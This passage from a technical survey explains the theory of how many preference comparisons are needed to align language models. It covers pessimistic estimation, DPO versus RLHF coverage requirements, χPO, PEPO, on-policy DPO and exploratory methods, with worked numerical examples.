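In Zhu and colleagues' counterexample, which has one prompt and four responses, the greedy policy keeps a value gap of at least 0.1. The true reward weights are $w^*=(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$. Every response has a 0 in the third position, so the third weight serves only to make the weights sum to zero, as the setting requires. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, and one is between responses 2 and 3.

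| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons | Learned reward after an unlucky label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Responses 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so for large n their labels fix the second weight near 0.1. Only one label, from comparing responses 2 and 3, gives information about the first weight. Response 3 is better than response 2 by 1, but a labeller prefers response 2 with probability σ(−1), or 27%. When that happens, the likelihood increases with the first weight, so the maximum likelihood estimate of that weight is about 1.36, the largest value the bound B = 2 allows. The greedy policy then chooses response 1, which is worse than response 4 by 1.0.

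The expected value gap therefore approaches 0.27 for large n. The more conservative count in the published proof gives 0.13. The data-weighted parameter error still goes to zero, because the first weight is off by 2.36 but only one in n comparisons tests it, which adds only 5.6/n to the squared error.

The example depends on the second pair becoming rarer as n grows. If that pair made up a fixed 1% of the data, maximum likelihood would eventually learn the first weight and find the best response. But however large a language dataset is, some responses appear in it only once or not at all, so the example is less contrived than it looks.

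### Pessimism with linear rewards

The data are sufficient if the learner treats its estimate of the first weight as unreliable. Response 4 appears in no comparison, but its reward relative to response 3 equals the second weight, which n − 1 labels measure.

Pessimistic maximum likelihood does this by keeping every weight vector that is statistically compatible with the labels. With Σₙ, κ and the curvature s as before, the set is

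$$W=\Big\{w:\ \|w-\hat w\|_{\Sigma_n+\kappa I}\le f\Big\},\qquad f=C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{s^2n}+\kappa B^2}.$$

By the maximum-likelihood bound, W contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. The method scores each policy by its worst case over W and returns the policy with the best score:

$$\hat J(\pi)=\min_{w\in W}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[w^\top(\psi(x,\pi(x))-v)\big].$$

Here π(x) is the response that the policy chooses. The reference vector v is necessary because comparisons show only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them cannot measure the weight on the first feature, so without v the penalty on both can grow without limit, even though that weight doesn't affect which response is better. Setting v to (1, 0) prevents this. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data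 as v.

In the four-response example, let v be the features of response 3. Whenever W contains the true weights, the worst-case score is at most −0.9 for response 1 and at most −1 for response 2, while response 3 scores exactly 0. The method therefore chooses response 3 or 4 and loses at most 0.1. It switches to response 4 once the labels show that the second weight is positive, which takes several thousand comparisons by the large-sample approximation.

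The general bound follows from splitting the value gap into three parts. With both values measured relative to v,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest score. The last cannot be positive either, because a worst case over a set that includes the truth never exceeds the truth. Only the first bracket remains, and it concerns the best policy alone. Bounding it gives

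$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 2f\,\Lambda,\qquad \Lambda=\big\|(\Sigma_n+\kappa I)^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\psi(x,\pi^*(x))]-v\big)\big\|.$$

When Σₙ is invertible and κ is zero, reaching a value gap of ε takes on the order of $\Lambda^2(d+\log(1/\delta))/(s^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons. Zhu and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no offline method improves the dependence on Λ, d and n by more than a constant factor.

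The coefficient Λ² replaces the 1/λ of the parameter-error bound. Λ² depends on how well the comparisons cover one direction, from the reference features to those of the best policy, whereas λ depends on the direction they cover worst. In the example, Λ² stays close to 1 and λ is 1/n. The parameter-error condition then requires a multiple of n/ε² comparisons, but the dataset has only n, so no dataset of this kind can satisfy it.

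### General reward models

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption of linear rewards. Its method accepts any class of reward functions, including neural networks, if the class contains the true reward and the rewards lie in a known range.

1. Fit the reward $\hat r$ that maximises the likelihood of the labels.
2. Keep every reward in the class whose log-likelihood falls short of that maximum by at most ζ.
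3. Score each policy by its expected reward minus that of a reference distribution, under the least favourable reward in the set, and return the policy with the best score.

The set in the second step plays the part of W, but it comes straight from the likelihood and needs no matrix of features. The slack ζ is proportional to $\log(N/\delta)$, where N is roughly the number of reward functions in the class that one can tell apart at resolution 1/n. For linear rewards, log N is of order d, up to a logarithm. With high probability the method achieves

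$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le \sqrt{\frac{c\,C_r^2\,\log(N/\delta)}{s^2\,n}}.$$

The coefficient $C_r$ is the largest value, over rewards in the class, of the average error on the target policy's responses, relative to the reference distribution, divided by the root-mean-square error on the compared pairs. If the reference distribution is the one that generated the data, $C_r^2$ is at most the largest density ratio between the target and sampling policies, and it can be much smaller. For linear rewards, the bound reduces to that of Zhu and colleagues, up to logarithmic factors.

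The bound holds for any target policy, not just the best one. If the target is the reference distribution itself, $C_r$ is zero, so the learned policy is at least as good as the data. Neither DPO nor a greedy policy has this guarantee.

Two obstacles limit the method's use for language models. First, its third step maximises over policies and minimises over rewards at once, which is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues propose turning the likelihood constraint into a penalty. Second, coverage must hold for whole responses. A policy that makes each token at most 1.1 times as likely as the sampling policy does can still make a 100-token response about 14,000 times as likely. Zhan and colleagues prove that token-level coverage isn't enough when labellers judge finished responses. In the worst case, the value gap stays above a constant for every n, even if the true reward is a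 sum of rewards for single steps.

### Coverage of one policy and coverage of every policy

The three-part split also shows where the stronger requirement comes from. Replace the worst-case score with the ordinary estimate, and the last bracket becomes the amount by which the estimate overrates the learned policy. To bound it, let e(x,y) be the error in the estimated reward, centred for each prompt, and let $C_\pi$ be the density ratio between π and the sampling policy, averaged over π's own responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

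$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big|\le\sqrt{C_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[e^2]},\qquad C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_s(y\mid x)} .$$

More labels shrink the error under the sampling policy but don't change the multiplier $C_\pi$. This multiplier may be modest for the best policy, but it isn't known in advance for the learned policy, which depends on the errors and tends to favour responses whose estimates are too high. A guarantee for the ordinary estimate therefore has to allow for the largest $C_\pi$ in the policy class. Pessimism removes this requirement by eliminating the last bracket.

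Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, all equally likely in the data, and the target policy spreads its probability evenly over the 100 good ones. Then $C_{\pi^*}$ is 10. The coefficient needed to cover all policies is 1,000, since some policy puts all its probability on one response. If n is proportional to the coefficient, requiring only single-policy coverage cuts the number of comparisons in the bound by a factor of 100.

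Single-policy guarantees compare the learned policy only with policies that the data cover. If labellers would strongly prefer a kind of response that the sampling policy never produces, a pessimistic algorithm will not find it.

### Why DPO needs the stronger condition

DPO has a KL penalty in the objective from which it derives, so one might expect it to stay near the reference policy. Its loss, however, contains only the responses in the dataset. Take a prompt with three responses, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 49.95%, 49.95% and 0.1%, and suppose that every comparison is between A and B. Now consider two policies:

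- 59.94% for A, 39.96% for B and 0.1% for C;
- 6% for A, 4% for B and 90% for C.

Both policies make A 1.5 times as likely as B, so they have the same DPO loss, and the data give no reason to prefer either one. The KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.02 for the first and 5.9 for the second. RLHF estimates this divergence on responses sampled from the policy during training, so at β = 0.1 its KL penalty is 0.002 for the first policy and 0.59 for the second.

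Song and colleagues show that DPO needs data that cover every policy in the class, while RLHF needs data that cover only the policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference, because its penalty keeps the learned policy within that range. Applying the penalty requires sampling responses and computing their probabilities, but no extra labels.

Measurements of drift are consistent with the argument. *Beyond RLHF* reports experiments that trained Pythia, an open language model, to summarise Reddit posts. At 2.8 billion parameters, the KL divergence from the reference policy was 64 after DPO and 25 after RLHF; at 6.9 billion, it was 54 and 24. Drift doesn't seem to explain most of the difference in quality, though. GPT-4 preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 47% of the time after DPO and 72% after RLHF. A variant of the DPO loss with an explicit KL penalty on sampled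 responses cut the divergence to 31 but raised the win rate only to 49%.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Zhu and colleagues regard the KL penalty in RLHF as a practical form of pessimism, and their theory helps justify it. Huang and colleagues agree about the penalty's purpose but prove that it is too weak to prevent over-optimization, in which further training raises the estimated reward but lowers the true reward.

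A response that makes up 0.1% of the reference policy's output appears about twice in 1,000 comparisons, so a couple of unlucky labels can easily make its estimated reward too high by 1. If rewards are otherwise equal and β = 0.1, the closed form multiplies the response's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which raises its probability from 0.1% to 96%. The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio, while by the inequality above the possible error grows with the square root of the average ratio.

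Chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO, penalises that average ratio directly. It adds the χ²-divergence, which equals $C_\pi-1$ up to a constant factor when the reference policy generated the data, to the KL term. In the DPO loss this is a change of one line. Where DPO has $\log z$, with $z=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, χPO has

$$z+\log z .$$

Raising z to 1,000 now requires the implied reward to rise by about 1,000β, compared with 7β under DPO. In the example above, the overrated response ends up with a probability of 0.9% instead of 96%. Its probability would be just as low if the response really were better by 1, so this caution also holds back responses that are better.

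For a class of |Π| policies, rewards with range R, and β chosen well, the value gap of χPO is at most of order

$$e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Only the target policy's coverage appears in the bound. The penalty on the target policy is about $\beta C_{\pi^*}$, and weakening it increases the estimation error, which is of order 1/(βn). The best balance has β proportional to $1/\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}n}$, which is hard to set because a developer doesn't know $C_{\pi^*}$. If β is simply proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, the bound grows with $C_{\pi^*}$ instead of its square root, so a coefficient four times as large requires 16 times as many comparisons instead of four.

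The theorem assumes that the policy class contains the optimum of the modified objective and that the reference policy generated the compared responses. The second assumption often fails, and the ratio z then measures distance from a distribution that did not generate the data. For example, UltraFeedback, a public dataset that many developers use, contains responses from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, and outsiders cannot compute the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to its responses.

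### Pessimism without knowing the data distribution

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, obtain a single-policy guarantee without that assumption. Their method, PEPO, trains several policies on separate portions of the data and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. The policies should tend to disagree more where the data are thin.

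PEPO first splits the comparisons into L subsets of equal size and trains one policy on each. It uses the DPO loss with a small positive number added inside σ, so each policy learns a smaller reward gap from a given win rate. In the theory, this number is the log-odds of the observed win rate minus the log-odds after two further losses. It is 0.51 for a response that won 7 of 10 comparisons and 0.06 for one that won 70 of 100.

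The output policy then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest value that any of the L policies assigns to it:

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \min_{\ell\le L}\ \pi_\ell(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)} .$$

The factor with $\zeta_\ell(x)$ puts the L implied rewards on a common scale, using the average over responses to the same prompt in the other subsets. Ignoring this factor, suppose one policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%, and another gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The lower probability for each response is 50%, 10% and 10%, and these sum to 70%. After dividing by that sum, A has 71%, and C, on which the policies disagree most, has 14%.

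Summing the minima over all possible responses is intractable, so PEPO uses rejection sampling. It draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it with probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's probability for the response. In the example, it accepts 70% of the draws. The more the policies disagree about a prompt, the longer PEPO takes to answer. Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could decline to answer after too many rejections.

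Their theorem applies to the tabular setting, which has finite numbers of prompts |X| and responses |Y| and lets the policy choose every probability freely. With

$$L=\Big\lceil \tfrac72\log\big(|X||Y|^2/\delta\big)\Big\rceil$$

subsets, the penalised value gap is, up to logarithms, at most the smaller of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi^*}\,e^{R}\,|X||Y|^2}{n}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{C_\infty\,e^{R}\,|X||Y|^2}{\beta n},$$

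where $C_\infty$ is the largest density ratio between the target and sampling policies. The proof follows the three-part split. With enough subsets, the lowest estimate is very likely to lie below the truth, and only the target's coverage then enters the bound. Extra subsets are harmful, because each policy sees fewer comparisons and the squared error grows with L². The best L is therefore the smallest that ensures pessimism.

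When $C_{\pi^*}$ is unknown, the number of comparisons PEPO needs includes a factor of $e^RC_{\pi^*}|Y|^2$, compared with $e^{4R}C_{\pi^*}^2|Y|$ for χPO in the same setting. Ignoring logarithms, PEPO needs fewer comparisons when |Y| is less than $e^{3R}C_{\pi^*}$. For 100 responses and R = 1, this requires $C_{\pi^*}$ to be above about 5.

The theorem is of no practical use for estimating how many labels a language model needs. With 1,000 prompts, 100 responses to each, $C_{\pi^*}=10$, R = 1 and a target gap of 0.1, it gives 27 billion comparisons before logarithmic factors. At 95% confidence, those factors include L² for L = 67, which multiplies the count by about 4,500. A language model also has far more than 100 possible responses to a prompt, and it can generalize across similar prompts and responses, which the tabular setting excludes. χPO has a guarantee for general policy classes but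 requires the data distribution to be known. Barla and colleagues list as an open problem finding a method that works beyond the tabular setting without knowing that distribution.

The experiments use a simpler version of PEPO with two or three policies. It takes the minimum one token at a time, so the theorem does not cover it. Barla and colleagues trained models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and had a language model judge their answers to AlpacaEval 2, a standard set of instructions. Under DPO, the win rate against the initial model rose for a few epochs (passes through the data) and then fell well below its peak. Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not select the best model. PEPO's win rate rose and then held steady. At their best epochs, PEPO reached 76% and χPO 71% on Llama-3-8B, and 87% and 83% on Mistral-7B, with standard errors of less than two points. This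 supports pessimism as a remedy for over-optimization, though the test favours PEPO, because the data come from other models and χPO's guarantee does not hold for such data.

### When KL regularisation gives a 1/n rate

All the bounds for reward alone in this section shrink as $n^{-1/2}$. The second of PEPO's two bounds shrinks as 1/n, and so do several others for the penalised value gap. As in the DPO bound of Nika and colleagues, the reason is that this gap grows with the square of an error that falls as $n^{-1/2}$. If a policy has the closed form with an estimate $\hat r$ in place of r, then for errors that are small compared with β,

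$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)\approx\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\hat r-r\big],$$

averaged over prompts. Take two responses that the reference policy makes equally likely, with a true reward gap of 1 and β = 1. An error of 0.1 in the estimated gap costs 0.001, and an error of 0.05 costs a quarter of that. A greedy policy has no such cushion: when two rewards are close, a small error can make it switch entirely to the worse response.

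Once the errors exceed β, the approximation fails and the policy behaves much like a greedy one. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, locate the transition. Their setting differs from preference learning in one important way: each data point is a numerical reward for one response, with noise, and not a comparison of two. The algorithm averages the observed rewards for each response, subtracts a penalty proportional to one over the square root of the number of observations, and puts the result into the closed form. With rewards between 0 and 1 and data from the reference policy, its penalised value gap is, up to logarithms,

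$$\frac{|X||Y|C_\infty}{\beta n}\ \text{ if } n\ge\frac{|X||Y|C_\infty}{\beta^2},\qquad\sqrt{\frac{|X||Y|C_\infty}{n}}\ \text{ otherwise,}$$

and they prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, again up to logarithms.

The two expressions are equal when both are β, so the faster rate begins only after the value gap has fallen to about β. With β = 0.1, reaching that point takes about 2,000 observations for one prompt with 10 responses and $C_\infty=2$, and 100 million for 1,000 prompts with 100 responses each and $C_\infty=10$. A comparison carries less information about rewards than a numerical score, so there is no reason to expect the faster rate to begin earlier with comparisons.

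Data that covers the target policy's responses may not be enough. The approximation takes the variance over those responses, but the exact expression involves policies between the target and the learned policy, and an overrated response can shift these policies toward responses outside the data. According to Ji and colleagues, the first 1/n bound for offline data therefore required coverage of every policy, and later work reduced this requirement to the target alone by adding pessimism.

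They also cite a bound by Wu and colleagues for comparisons, of order $e^{1/\beta}\log N/(\beta n)$, that needs neither pessimism nor a separate coverage condition. The exponential replaces the coverage coefficient because the closed form limits the density ratio to at most $e^{1/\beta}$ when rewards are between 0 and 1. The factor $e^{1/\beta}/\beta$ is about 2.7 at β = 1, where pessimism would bring little benefit, and about 220,000 at β = 0.1.

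The faster rate also depends on keeping the penalty in the score. If the policy is scored on reward alone, the remainder in the bounds of Nika and colleagues returns, and the best choice of β again gives a rate of $n^{-1/2}$.

### Learning a target distribution

*Beyond RLHF* obtains a 1/n rate by a different route, with no reward in the definition of success. It assumes that an ideal language model π* exists and that labellers prefer a response more often the more probable it is under π*:

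$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)^g}{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)^g+\pi^*(y_2\mid x)^g}.$$

The exponent g sets how strongly preferences favor the response that is more probable under π*. This is the Bradley–Terry model with reward $g\log\pi^*$, and the learner must recover π*.

One of the proposed methods, preference distillation, starts by fitting a reward model to the labels. It then replaces each label with the reward model's estimate of the preference probability and trains the policy to reproduce these probabilities on the same pairs. If the reward model puts a pair at 73%, the policy learns 73% instead of a win or a loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant that can grow exponentially with the range of the log-probabilities,

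$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*\|\hat\pi\big)\le\frac{C_\Pi}{g^2}\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The coefficient $C_\Pi$ is a measure of all-policy coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all candidate policies in the class, of the implied reward's error on π*'s responses to its error on the sampling policy's responses. It can be finite even when the largest density ratio is infinite, if the class is restricted enough that an implied reward with errors on unseen responses also has errors on seen ones.

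This 1/n bound on the KL divergence is weaker than a 1/n bound on the penalised value gap. For a reward with range 1, two policies at KL divergence D can differ in expected reward by as much as $\sqrt{D/2}$, so a divergence that falls as 1/n guarantees only that the value gap falls as $n^{-1/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 still allows a gap of 0.1. The order of the arguments also matters, because the penalised value gap contains KL(π̂‖π*), and reversing the arguments again multiplies the bound by a factor exponential in the reward range.

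Distillation has the same bound as fitting the policy to the labels directly, so the reward model brings no saving as long as both steps use the same pairs. *Beyond RLHF* derives a better bound for a third method, which is close to RLHF and trains the policy on its own samples, scored by the reward model:

$$\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}+\frac{C_{\mathcal R}}{g^2}\cdot\frac{\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}.$$

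Here coverage multiplies only the complexity of the reward class $\mathcal R$. If log|Π| is 1,000, log|𝓡| is 50, both coverage coefficients are 10, and g = 1, the leading terms are 1,500/n instead of 10,000/n, and this improvement requires no new labels.

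## How new comparisons from the current policy change the count

When the best responses are rare in a fixed dataset, a learner needs either a great many comparisons or a method that avoids those responses. A developer who can still collect labels during training can instead have labellers compare new pairs of responses generated by the partly trained policy, then continue training on these on-policy comparisons. Kim and colleagues prove that on-policy comparisons can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, because coverage improves as the policy does.

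### What an offline learner cannot avoid

Kim and colleagues define the coverage coefficient as the smallest number k such that, in every feature direction, the target policy's responses vary at most k times as much as the sampling policy's. Let C(r) be the largest such coefficient over all sampling policies whose parameters lie within distance r of the target's; C(r) is at most $e^{2r}$. The reference policy has parameters θ = 0 and the target lies within distance B of it, so C(B), or C for short, applies at the start of training.

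Their lower bound concerns any method that sees only n labelled pairs from the reference policy. For some target, the expected sum of absolute parameter errors is at least of order

$$d\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}} .$$

Reaching an average error of ε per parameter takes at least on the order of C/ε² comparisons with any method. If another model generated the pairs, that model's coverage replaces C.

The proof uses a single prompt with d + 1 responses. The reference policy gives one of them a probability of 1 − q and splits the small remainder q equally among the other d. The target policy is close to uniform, so it makes the rare responses common. Relative to uniform, it raises the log-probability of half of the rare responses by a small amount τ and lowers that of the other half by τ. The learner has to find out which responses are in each half.

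There are exponentially many ways to choose the halves so that any two of these patterns differ on a constant fraction of the responses. Telling the patterns apart takes about d units of information. A pair provides information only if it contains a rare response, which happens with probability at most 2q, and it then provides an amount of order τ². All n pairs together provide about nqτ². If τ² is a small constant times d/(nq), this is too little information, and the learner picks a wrong pattern at least half the time. Each wrong pattern gives an error of order dτ, or $d\sqrt{d/(nq)}$. In this construction C is about d/q, which gives the bound.

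With d = 10 and q = 0.1, each rare response makes up 1% of the reference policy's output, and C is about 100. Earlier work showed that any learner needs about C samples before it can learn anything about such a target. The new theorem shows that C also multiplies the number of comparisons an offline learner needs after that point.

### Coverage improves round by round

On-policy DPO, in the simple form that Kim and colleagues analyse, repeats three steps:

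1. Draw n prompts and sample two responses to each from the current policy.
2. Have the pairs labelled.
3. Minimise the DPO loss on this batch alone, with the original reference policy in the loss.

Let $r_k$ bound the Euclidean parameter error before round k. With high probability, and up to a logarithm, the error after the round satisfies

$$r_{k+1}^2\le\frac{A}{n}\,C(r_k),\qquad A\ \text{of order}\ \frac{e^{4\beta B}\,d}{\lambda_*\,\beta^2},$$

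where $\lambda_*$ is the coverage number that pairs from the target policy would have. This is the d/n rate from the maximum-likelihood argument, multiplied by the coverage of the policy that generated the batch. A smaller error brings the sampling policy closer to the target, which lowers C and so reduces the next error.

Suppose coverage is as bad as the general limit allows, C(r) = $e^{2r}$, with a starting error of 5 and a batch size that makes A/n equal to 0.0002. C then starts at about 22,000. The error bound falls from 5 to 2.1 after the first batch, then to 0.12, 0.016 and 0.014 after the next three. Further batches hardly change it, because C is close to 1 and only the batch size limits precision. An offline learner with the same four batches' worth of labels, all from the reference policy, would have a bound of 1.05. It would need about 21,000 batches' worth to reach 0.014.

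The first batch has to be large enough to start this process. If A/n were 0.002 instead, the bound after the first round would be 6.6, which is worse than the starting value, and the theorem would not guarantee any progress. Kim and colleagues require n to exceed a threshold proportional to C.

Like the earlier bounds, this one doesn't give useful absolute numbers. With d = 10, β = 0.2 and the best possible $\lambda_*$, the published constants give a batch size of more than a trillion comparisons in this example.

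### The total, and the term that limits it

In their introduction, Kim and colleagues give the on-policy total as C ln(1/ε), against C/ε² offline. For C = 100 and ε = 0.01, constants aside, that is about 460 comparisons against 1,000,000. The full result is less dramatic. When β is about 1/B, the on-policy total is, up to logarithms, the larger of

$$\frac{B^2}{\varepsilon^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad C\,\ln\frac{B}{\varepsilon}.$$

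No sampling scheme could reach that precision with 460 labels. An error of ε in θ corresponds to an error of βε, or ε/B, in a reward gap. By the standard-error formula used earlier, estimating even one gap that precisely takes at least 4B²/ε² labels, however good the coverage, because each label is a noisy yes or no.

C can be large only if B is large. In the lower-bound construction, B is about 1 + ln C. The table uses this value of B and leaves out constants and the number of features.

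| C | ε | Offline: C/ε² | On-policy, precision: B²/ε² | On-policy, coverage: C ln(B/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 3,100 | 400 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 million | 310,000 | 630 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 100 million | 22,000 | 5 million |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 10 billion | 2.2 million | 7.3 million |

On-policy sampling reduces the count more when the reference policy covers the target badly. The reduction is only about threefold at C = 100, but about 1,400-fold at C = 1 million and ε = 0.01. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. For a small enough target gap, its bound for online RLHF is of order 1/ε² and does not depend on the number of responses or on other measures of complexity.

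The rounds can differ in size. Reducing the error by a fixed fraction takes a batch proportional to C(r)/r². With C(r) = $e^{2r}$, that ratio is 881 at r = 5, 7.4 at r = 1, and about 10,000 at r = 0.01. Kim and colleagues conclude that a developer should collect more labels early, when coverage is poor, and late, when precision matters, with smaller batches in between. If coverage improves fast enough, the total is about the sum of the first and last batches, instead of the largest batch times the number of rounds.

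### What the result assumes

Labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the reward and prompt distribution must stay the same in every round. The policy class must be log-linear with fixed features and contain the target. The target's responses must vary in every feature direction, since $\lambda_*$ would otherwise be zero. Coverage must also improve fairly smoothly as the policy approaches the target, but this condition is mild because one can always use $e^{2r}$ in place of the true coefficient.

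If β is about 1/B, the range of rewards stays bounded. Otherwise, the number of comparisons on-policy DPO needs is multiplied by $e^{4\beta B}$.

The reference policy in step 3 must also stay fixed. Some iterative methods penalise distance from the previous round's policy instead. If every update is exact, K rounds then produce

$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{K r(x,y)/\beta},$$

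which is the optimum for β/K. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore have the same effect as β = 0.1. Kim and colleagues point out this flaw in REBEL, a method that trains the policy to reproduce the reward gaps given by a reward model. They repair it by keeping the original reference policy or by subtracting what the policy has already learned from the reward.

Training on numerical gaps also removes the noise of yes-or-no labels. Kim and colleagues prove that, for their corrected version, an error comparable to the parameter error falls as 1/n instead of $n^{-1/2}$ until it reaches the reward model's error. Here n is the number of pairs the reward model scores, and it excludes the human comparisons needed to train the reward model.

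### A sampler that needs two rounds

On-policy DPO depends on C because its first batch comes from the reference policy. Kim and colleagues remove this dependence by drawing half of each batch from a distribution chosen in advance to make the comparisons informative.

The idea comes from optimal experimental design. Given a candidate distribution over responses, each response's score is its squared distance from the average features, divided by the variance of the features. A high score means the data would leave that response's reward uncertain. A G-optimal design minimises the highest score, and Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that this minimum equals the number of features. In the earlier example with responses A and B and one feature, the highest score is 99 for a policy that produces A 1% of the time and 1 for an even split.

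Preference data need an adjustment because only differences between responses to the same prompt are informative. Kim and colleagues first compute a design over the responses to each prompt and subtract that design's average features. They then compute a second design to decide how often each prompt should appear. This keeps the largest value to at most d², and they leave open whether a bound of d is possible.

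Training takes two rounds, each with half its pairs from the design and half from the current policy. The first round makes the error small enough everywhere that the new policy covers the target policy well. The second round uses pairs from that new policy to refine the estimate. If we measure error as the root-mean-square over the target policy's responses, a batch of order $dB^2/\varepsilon^2$, which does not involve $C$ or $\lambda_*$, is enough up to logarithmic factors.

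For a language model, this is more a proof of what is possible than a practical procedure. Computing the design requires considering every response to every prompt, and the most informative responses in feature space may be ones that no fluent model would write. The design also draws prompts in proportions chosen for information, which may differ from the mix of prompts users send.

### When the first policy almost never gives a good response

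On-policy sampling can improve coverage only if the good responses turn up in the first place. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, give a case with one prompt and two responses in which they do not. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy that makes the better response so rare that online DPO, with one new pair per round, can miss it for

$$\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

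rounds. With constant probability, every policy up to then has a penalised value gap of at least 1/8. This is only 6 rounds at β = 0.05 but about 134,000 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the result does not apply. It does not conflict with the fast convergence of Kim and colleagues, whose first batch must already exceed C, and C is enormous in this example.

The alternative is to explore deliberately. Exploratory preference optimization, or XPO, draws one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, and adds a term to the DPO loss:

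$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $\tilde y_i$ are the reference policy's responses and α sets the strength of exploration. Minimising this term moves probability away from what the reference policy usually produces. In the closed form, a response's log-probability rises with its reward and falls as Z(x) grows. The labels largely fix the relative rewards of familiar responses, so the term favours a large Z(x), which means high estimated rewards for unfamiliar ones. The policy then produces some of these. If they are good, it has found an improvement, and if they are bad, the labels correct the estimate. This is the opposite of pessimism, which suits a learner that cannot check its guesses.

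Up to logarithms and polynomial factors in the reward range R, XPO reaches a penalised value gap of ε with

$$\frac{e^{4R}\,C_{\text{cov}}\,\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons. The coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$, called coverability, is the largest density ratio between any policy in the class and the best possible sampling distribution. The reference policy's own coverage does not enter. With two responses, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most 2, because an even split covers every policy, however rare one of them is under the reference policy.

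Coverability still depends on the policy class. If the class contains all possible policies over 100-token responses, its coverability is as large as the number of possible responses, so the bound helps only if the class is much more restricted. The new term also makes the loss non-convex, even for log-linear policies, but the theorem assumes that training finds the minimum.

### The cost of a wide reward range

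The factor $e^{4R}$ is about 55 for R = 1 and 490 million for R = 5. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this exponential dependence on the reward range is avoidable and results from the choice of opponent. Xie and colleagues had considered it intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

Two candidate responses with rewards 6 and 4 win 99.8% and 98.2% of the time against an opponent with reward 0, and separating those rates by two standard errors takes about 330 comparisons of each. Against an opponent with reward 4, they win 88% and 50% of the time, and about 10 comparisons of each are enough. XPO draws opponents from the reference policy, so they become less informative as the policy being trained improves.

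The algorithm of Chen and colleagues, SE-POPO, replaces the opponent at intervals. It starts with the reference policy as the opponent and trains a policy to beat it. That policy becomes the opponent for the next interval, and so on for R intervals, rounded up. Each interval needs to gain only a constant amount of reward. Once the opponent is good enough, a lemma converts win rates into rewards without an exponential factor: if response y is at most 1 better than the opponent y′, and y* is the best response, then

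$$r(y^*)-r(y)\le 20R\,\big[P(y^*\succ y')-P(y\succ y')\big].$$

The exploration bonus also changes, from favouring a high estimated reward, as in XPO, to favouring a high estimated chance of beating the opponent. The resulting count is of order $dR^7\log N/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. At R = 5, R⁷ is about 78,000, compared with 490 million for the exponential factor. This comparison leaves out constants, but R⁷ grows more slowly than an exponential in R, so the new count is smaller once R is large enough.

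The theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features of the pair, which fits awkwardly with a logistic curve. Chen and colleagues extend the theorem to more general classes in an appendix.

In their experiments, the gains from exploration are small. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, with a reward model as the labeller. On prompts like those in training, the win rates were 73.3% for SE-POPO, 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for iterative DPO, which has no exploration term. On AlpacaEval 2, with a different judge and a correction for length, they were 40.1%, 38.2% and 36.1%. The small gains don't contradict the theory, because exploration matters less for a model that already gives reasonable answers.

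### Choosing which pairs to label

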